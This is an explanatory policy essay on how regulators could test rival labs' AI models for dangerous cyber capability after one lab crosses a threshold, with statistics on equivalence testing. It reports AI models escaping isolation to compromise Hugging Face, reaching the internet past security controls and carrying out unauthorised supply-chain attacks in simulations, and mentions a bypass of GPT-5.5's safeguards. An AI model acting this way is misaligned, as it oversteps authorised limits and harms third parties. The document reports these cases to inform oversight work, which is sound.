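# Testing rival AI developers' models after one lab crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

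## Why would one lab's finding lead anyone to test its rivals?

Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, test their models for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Sometimes a company finds one. Its competitors build similar systems, so their models may have the same ability, whether or not anyone has looked for it, but they may not. A government deciding whether to extend precautions, or an outright pause, from one company to the rest would want to know whether the other companies' models have the ability. How much it can learn from testing them directly depends partly on statistics and partly on the testers' access, effort and time.

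### Thresholds and tests

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator names in advance as requiring stronger precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises precautions that include tighter security and filters that screen conversations for weapons-related requests.

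Documents of this kind are called *safety frameworks*. In them, a developer lists its thresholds, how it will check whether a model has reached them, and what it will do when one has. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary.

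Developers run *capability evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test what a model can do rather than what it usually does. For cyber-attack, an evaluator might put the model inside a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. For biology, evaluators usually measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with the resources they would otherwise have. An evaluator might ask two groups of students to plan the same laboratory procedure, giving one group the model and the other a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

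A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities. A model that misses a software flaw on a single attempt may find it when the tester supplies a debugger, allows fifty attempts and lets the model write ten times as much. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, further training, repeated attempts and a larger computing budget.

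Commercial models also refuse many dangerous requests, and a test scores a refusal the same as a failure. Evaluators therefore want *safeguards-off access*, meaning a version of the model without its refusals and filters, so that the test measures ability rather than willingness. OpenAI gave its own evaluators something close to this in 2026, when it ran its models with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests to show the full risk, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models then got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

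On 18 August 2026, a few weeks after that incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the capability as finding unknown security flaws and working out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step.

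A *trigger finding* is one developer's finding that its own model has crossed a capability threshold, which raises the question of whether other developers' models have too. Here, Astra is the *reference model*, and a model from Anthropic or Google that someone tests for the same ability is a *rival model*. OpenAI's announcement is evidence about Astra, but it includes no measurements of rival models.

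### Why one company cannot easily stop alone

Precautions take money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that hasn't found a dangerous capability in its own models, perhaps because it ran weaker tests, doesn't have to take such precautions under its own rules. A full pause is a greater burden, since the company that pauses stops improving its product while the others continue.

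Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains a fuller version of the argument. It describes a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others continue without any, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells AI models, and Anthropic concedes that the situation had not yet arisen. But whoever makes the argument, its strength depends on whether the other developers have comparable models and how weak their protections are.

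Companies sometimes slow down alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model until at least January 2027, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Anthropic also plans an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on better models. Both companies acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial".

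Investors seem to have taken the pause calmly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs, and no evidence of what a year-long pause would cost. But the events of autumn 2026 do show that developers will hold back on their own for weeks at a time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in which Anthropic's only commitment on its own is to let outside evaluators work inside the firm. Limits on the rate of progress come in a later step that needs the whole industry and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, government support. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still argued for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",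 partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

When one lab finds a dangerous capability in its model, the right response depends on whether rivals' models have it too. If the rivals are well behind, the lab has time to make its model safe, and extending the pause to them would hold up models that lack the capability. If they have already caught up, a pause by one company does not reduce the danger. Rivals are poorly placed to settle the question themselves, because a developer that finds the capability in its own model takes on the burden of precautions, so a rival's silence is weak evidence that its model is harmless.

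### What Anthropic promises, and what it would need to know

Anthropic has written this dependence into its policy. Appendix A of version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, describes three scenarios, each requiring different evidence about competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know about competitors | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
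| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

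The requirement in the top row is the strictest. Meeting it means proving a negative about every competitor, both now and in the near future. Testing rivals' current models would not be enough, because a rival may be halfway through training its next one.

No row covers a competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and guards it badly. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, which follows from its collective-action argument. Nor does it promise to delay when it cannot tell how advanced its rivals' models are. Anthropic writes in the appendix that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment. It adds that it may pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

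Anthropic also limits the term "highly capable" to models past its threshold for automating AI research, so a trigger finding in biology or cyber-attacks would not activate the two commitments to delay. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, tightens the definition of the research threshold and leaves the three scenarios unchanged.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own contribution is small, it must also publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If this argument plays a major role, the executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the decision. These rules oblige Anthropic to show its reasoning about rivals but give it no new way to find out about them.

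### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's commitments become stricter when its rivals are behind or have strong safeguards. Most of the other companies' clauses instead let them loosen their commitments when a capable rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in the relevant area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions reproduced by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this.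 In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, so the clause may not last in this form.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies the idea to protecting models from theft. The company may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The February 2025 version went further, saying that adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind dropped that sentence but still wrote in September that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field applies them.

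Meta's framework of February 2025 makes comparison with other models part of the threshold itself. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as one that would not occur without this particular model. Read literally, the definition would exclude both models if Meta and a rival each had one that could guide the same attack, because neither would be indispensable. A regulator would have reason to look harder at Meta after a trigger finding at another company, but under Meta's wording that finding would be a reason to conclude that no threshold had been crossed. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

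All of these clauses, old and new, assume that a company can find out what its competitors' models are able to do.

### Why competitors are poor judges, and what a regulator could add

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can responsibly loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's model. They argue that the company would have to show that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks do not explain how a company would establish any of this.

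The main argument about capability is that developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model needed them, and explained that such judgments take longer as models near a threshold. A competitor has much less information. Model cards and press releases may be incomplete, exaggerate, or rest on tests that are not comparable. Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because companies keep some of them confidential and a model's behaviour does not reveal them all. The company making the judgment also has a commercial bias, since it saves money if it decides that the rival is dangerous and careless.

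The third judgment can be wrong even when the other two are right. A terrorist may not know which model is the riskiest, may find switching awkward, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Accidental harms grow with the number of users. If firms cite a rival's loosened safeguards to justify loosening their own, standards can fall across the industry, either quickly after one firm defects or in steps too small for anyone to notice.

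The brief argues from incentives and missing information. It does not count how often companies have misjudged one another, and it acknowledges that developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which would help. Its reasoning on access is still persuasive, and the Astra case supports it. When OpenAI reported its preliminary evidence, Astra was not yet on sale, so a competitor working only with released products could not have tested it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a later paper also from GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

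A regulator with access could do several things that a competitor cannot. It could test unreleased models, including with their safeguards off. It could run the reference model and every rival through the same tasks with the same *harness* (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps), which would avoid comparing figures that companies produced in different ways. It could also read internal test results without gaining a commercial advantage. However, the law might not let it demand all this.

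The companies have asked for similar measures. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Amodei describes giving evaluators employee-like access as the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for coordinated evaluation and common measurements.

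Access would supply the missing information, but it might not settle whether a model had crossed the dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4 and still could not say whether the model had crossed it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that tests a rival model can mistakenly impose rules on a developer whose model lacks the capability, or mistakenly clear one whose model has it. The second mistake begins with a *false negative*, in which the test fails to detect a capability the model has.

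When the regulator restricts a harmless model, the developer loses sales and falls behind its competitors, and its customers go without a better product. If the model would have been useful in medicine or in defending networks, the harm extends to other people too. But the developer knows it is losing out, so it has a strong reason to contest the finding and ask for another test.

Wrongly clearing a model mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, did not build the agents that broke into its systems. The victims of a cyber-attack or a deliberate epidemic would not know beforehand that a test had gone wrong, so nobody would appeal on their behalf, and the harm itself might be the first sign of the error. The developer of the reference model also loses, because it has paused while a competitor goes on offering the same dangerous capability.

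A little arithmetic shows how these costs bear on the decision. Let $p$ be the probability, after testing, that the rival model has the capability. Let $B$ be the cost of binding its developer wrongly and $C$ the cost of clearing it wrongly. Binding has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$ and clearing one of $pC$, so binding is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If wrongly binding a developer and wrongly clearing its model are equally bad, the regulator should bind only when the capability is more likely present than absent. If a wrongful clearance is nine times as bad, a probability above 10% is enough to bind, so a test that leaves a 20% chance of the capability does not justify clearing the model.

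Neither $B$ nor $C$ is fixed. $B$ is much smaller for a six-week pause that ends with a retest than for an open-ended pause. $C$ is smaller if equally dangerous models are already in wide use, but it does not fall to zero, for the reasons Williams and colleagues give about users, switching and combinations of models.

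## What happened when governments tested rivals for cyber-attack ability in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to only a small group of users. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release, tested it on a set of hacking exercises. Over the next few months AISI gave many of the same exercises to a model from OpenAI and three from Chinese companies, in one case together with its American counterpart. These tests are the closest real case to a regulator checking whether rivals' models have the same dangerous capability as one lab's, although neither government ran them to decide whether a rule should apply to a developer.

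### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's shorter exercises are *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. They have four levels of difficulty, from tasks suited to someone with a technical background and little security training to expert tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at this level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

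The longer exercises take place in simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic. Each attempt had a *token budget* of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), which limited how much text the model could read and write.

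The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. It has no security staff or defensive software, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

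Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and never properly faced the industrial part.

### GPT-5.5 three weeks later

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the new model scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and also averaged around 22 steps. It failed Cooling Tower too, again getting stuck before it reached the industrial equipment. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2026) concluded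 from the two sets of results that the models were comparable.

That is a reasonable reading, though the expert scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier, so that model's published score had changed by more than the gap between the two models' scores.

The timing matters more for a regulator. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, scored 52.4% on the same expert tasks. A regulator that responded to the Mythos announcement by testing GPT-5.4 would have found OpenAI well behind, but that finding would have been out of date within a month. The regulator could have known this in advance only with access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

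The Decoder reported that AISI saw the result as part of a trend in which hacking ability comes as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. Every leading developer is pursuing that progress, so if AISI is right, a finding like the one about Mythos Preview gives some reason to suspect that other leading models have similar abilities before anyone has tested them.

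When the results came out, GPT-5.5 was generally available but Mythos Preview was not (Willison, 2026). In six hours of work, AISI's researchers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from most attackers by restricting access, but by the end of April they could try GPT-5.5, a comparable model.

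### What changed when AISI tested again

AISI later received a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved after further training. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version, and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also rose, from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10, and AISI did not explain the change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and notes that a new version of an existing model can matter as much as a new release.

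The rise complicates any claim that the two companies' models were equal. They looked equal in April, but a newer Mythos then finished the range twice as often as the GPT-5.5 that AISI had. OpenAI may also have had a newer model by then. A regulator comparing developers would have to specify which versions it means and test them at about the same time.

Cooling Tower also shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated. In April, AISI could correctly report that no model had completed the range, but the next version of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name, could complete it.

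By then the shorter tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a tight cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the cap. AISI wrote that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the tasks could measure. Two models that score close to 100% may be equally capable, or one may be much better at problems the tests don't include.

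AISI also revised its estimate of how fast the whole field was improving. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a faster one.

### Models that anyone can download

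In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and then run or alter on their own machines. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described praise for it in Silicon Valley while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The article also described industry-wide confusion about how to measure AI risk. Open-weight models put more pressure on regulators than closed ones because a developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have already copied.

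AISI compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from American companies. It matched each with the older closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months for these recent models, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

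The lag depended on the exercise. On 70 of the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lagged further behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been a leading model for cyber-attack when it came out seven months earlier. AISI gave the range results less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

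The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found in its own evaluations that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were close to those of Opus 4.6. In its full report of 8 July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber-attack at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

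GLM-5.2 came out in June and resembled the best models of February. It was only four months behind, but it had not made the jump in cyber-attack ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A regulator using Mythos Preview as the reference model would have had fair grounds in July for thinking that GLM-5.2 did not match it. AISI said its figures could not predict whether later open-weight models would make the same jump.

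AISI also thought it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from them. An attacker might make that effort, and could afford many attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would make the model impossible to recall. AISI and CAISI tested it together while Moonshot still controlled access. CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

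The two institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known security flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. At the top level, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. With partial credit for earlier stages, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

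Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the range in one of its ten attempts. The published results for that range, all with a budget of 100 million tokens, are as follows.

| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
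| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | About 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not published as a figure |
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models by July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 |

These figures support the institutes' main conclusion that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models. But the institutes also concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, given access to the network. AISI had used nearly the same words about Mythos Preview in April. A regulator could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same ten attempts, depending on how it had defined the dangerous capability beforehand. If the definition was being able to carry out such attacks at all, Kimi K3 met it about three months after Mythos Preview did.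 If the definition was matching the best models of the day, Kimi K3 was far from meeting it, because those models had improved in the meantime.

Some critics objected that the token budget had held Kimi K3 back. They argued that Kimi K3 tends to use a lot of tokens and that the institutes' count included text the model was rereading, so 100 million tokens ran out sooner than the figure suggests. AISI's experience gives this some support, since it has found that recent models keep improving up to that limit and expects them to improve beyond it. A larger budget might well have taken Kimi K3 past step 17, but the budget seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The American models had the same cap on the range, and the widest gap was on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 built no attacks of the most serious kind.

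The institutes themselves listed other limits. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They therefore gave that estimate a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, which combine many more tasks. They had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models but not on Kimi K3. This probably made little difference, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

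The Decoder suggested that the weak result might be due to Kimi K3's training data. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data for a model trained on Claude outputs would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little attack work. This explanation is conjecture based on an accusation, but it shows how a rival could come close to the leaders on general tests and still lack cyber-attack ability, which only a direct test would reveal.

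### The gap in October

On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag in general AI ability at four months. The cyber index combines about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It is a weaker measure of a model's ability to find flaws, or to carry an attack through a whole network as AISI's ranges require.

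Six to seven months before October is March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. By this estimate, an ability that only a few closed models had in the spring was by autumn either already free to download or at most a few weeks from it. Epoch AI published a practical demonstration on 29 October. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

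### OpenAI's Astra models on a harder range

AISI later tested OpenAI's Astra models, which had led to the September trigger finding. One AISI study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), examined what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

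To test ability, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to remain unsolved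 for much longer.

Like the older ranges, Zero Energy had no security team watching, and AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that a setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI compared this to starting with a foothold inside the network, and plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside in the next version. The mistake weakens any claim that the models can get into such a network from outside. It does not explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

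AISI, a government body, said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. However, all three models tested were OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future, but three months after OpenAI's finding there was still no comparable result on Zero Energy for Anthropic's Claude Fable models or for Google's.

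### What a regulator could have done with the results

AISI says it tracks cyber abilities to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publish advice for businesses. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at its release. The official response to Zero Energy also focused on preparation. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed organisations that might come under attack, and no restriction on a developer depended on the scores.

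If a rule had depended on these tests, the successes would have been the easiest results to defend. When GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, OpenAI could not have blamed the result on an unskilled tester or a small budget, since either would have made success less likely. It could have argued that an undefended network with a planted route is a poor stand-in for the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The misconfiguration in Zero Energy would have given OpenAI a better argument, because it made the attack easier.

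Clearing a developer would have been harder to justify. Suppose a regulator had paused Anthropic over Mythos Preview and then, in July, exempted Moonshot because Kimi K3 scored significantly lower. Anthropic could reasonably have objected that the exemption was based on two preliminary tests, that Kimi K3 had completed the range once, and that its weights were due to become public within days.

AISI could describe GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos Preview without saying how large a difference would have made them dissimilar, because no decision depended on the answer. A regulator extending a pause would have had to choose that margin in advance and run enough attempts to tell whether the difference between the models fell within it.

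## How close must two models' results be to count as the same capability?

"The same capability" can mean that a rival model crosses the same threshold as the reference model, or that it performs about as well as the reference model. The same test results can support either claim without supporting the other.

### A fixed threshold or a match with the reference model

Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones once. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, so this run puts Kimi K3 over a threshold defined as being able to take over a small, weakly defended network. CAISI noted that four closed models already on public release had also finished the range. But the best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 came nowhere near that rate.

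A rival model can also be close to the reference model but below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of at least 25%, and the true rates are 30% for the reference model and 22% for the rival. The rival is below the threshold even though it is only eight percentage points behind. Such cases may well be common, because a developer that tests every new version will tend to discover that a model has crossed the threshold when it is only just above it.

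The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) separates similar questions about drugs. A company may try to show "absolute efficacy", meaning that its drug works better than no treatment, or "relative efficacy", meaning that it is not worse than an established drug by more than an acceptable amount. A drug that passes the first test can still fail the second.

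Asking whether a rival's model crosses the threshold is closer to the purpose of a safety rule than asking whether it equals the first model. A rule meant to prevent break-ins should cover any model that can carry them out, even if another model does it more often. This is hard to apply because developers write their thresholds in words, and no test score corresponds exactly to OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra by weighing several evaluations. A regulator may be unable to repeat that judgement for a rival's model, but it can give both models the same tasks and use Astra's results as a stand-in for the threshold.

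The comparison model has to stay fixed at the version that produced the trigger finding. If a rule compared rivals with the best models of the day, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, a dangerous rival could escape the rule because the leading models had improved.

### What ten runs can show

GPT-5.5 initially finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and the first version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 1, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same true success rate. The runs therefore give no evidence that their true rates differ.

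The runs are consistent with the models being the same or very different. A rough 90% interval for the difference extends from GPT-5.5 being about 40 points worse to its being about 20 points better. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that the things compared are equivalent or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. If a rule treated "no significant difference" as sameness, a regulator that wanted to bind a rival could ensure that result by running very few tests.

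Ten runs per model can be enough to detect a large difference. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs and the best American model in 7 of 10, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Comparing Kimi K3 with the next best model, which succeeded in 6 of 10, gives about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times, which gives a *p*-value of 0.37. The newer Mythos may have been better, as its success on Cooling Tower suggests, but the runs on The Last Ones do not establish it.

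With enough data, a test can have the opposite problem and detect differences too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of the twelve models analysed did better in one language than in the other by a statistically detectable margin. Each margin was less than five points, so the scores counted as equivalent under the study's ten-point tolerance.

### Tests designed to show similarity

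To show that two models are similar, a tester first has to say how similar. The *equivalence margin*, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Let $p_A$ be the reference model's true success rate, $p_B$ the rival's, and $\Delta = p_B - p_A$. The tester then starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin, and tries to reject it in both directions:

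$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge \varepsilon.$$

This is the *two one-sided tests* procedure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) credits it to Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who published it in 1987 as a way to judge whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, passing both is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lying between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

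A *non-inferiority test* keeps only the first half. It asks whether the rival is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the reference model, and places no limit on how much better it may be. With $n$ runs of each model and observed success rates $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$, the rival passes if

$$\hat p_B - \hat p_A - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)+\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}} > -\varepsilon.$$

The formula is only approximate for small samples, but it shows how little ten runs can establish. If the reference model succeeds 3 times in 10 and the margin is ten points, the rival has to succeed at least 6 times in 10 before the tester can conclude that it is no more than ten points worse.

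Drug companies use the non-inferiority test mainly because placebos can be unethical. When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, researchers usually cannot give half the patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a British trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia as a point of comparison. The trial's margin was eight percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, and its 90% interval, from −3.8 to 3.9, was within the margin, so the investigators could conclude non-inferiority.

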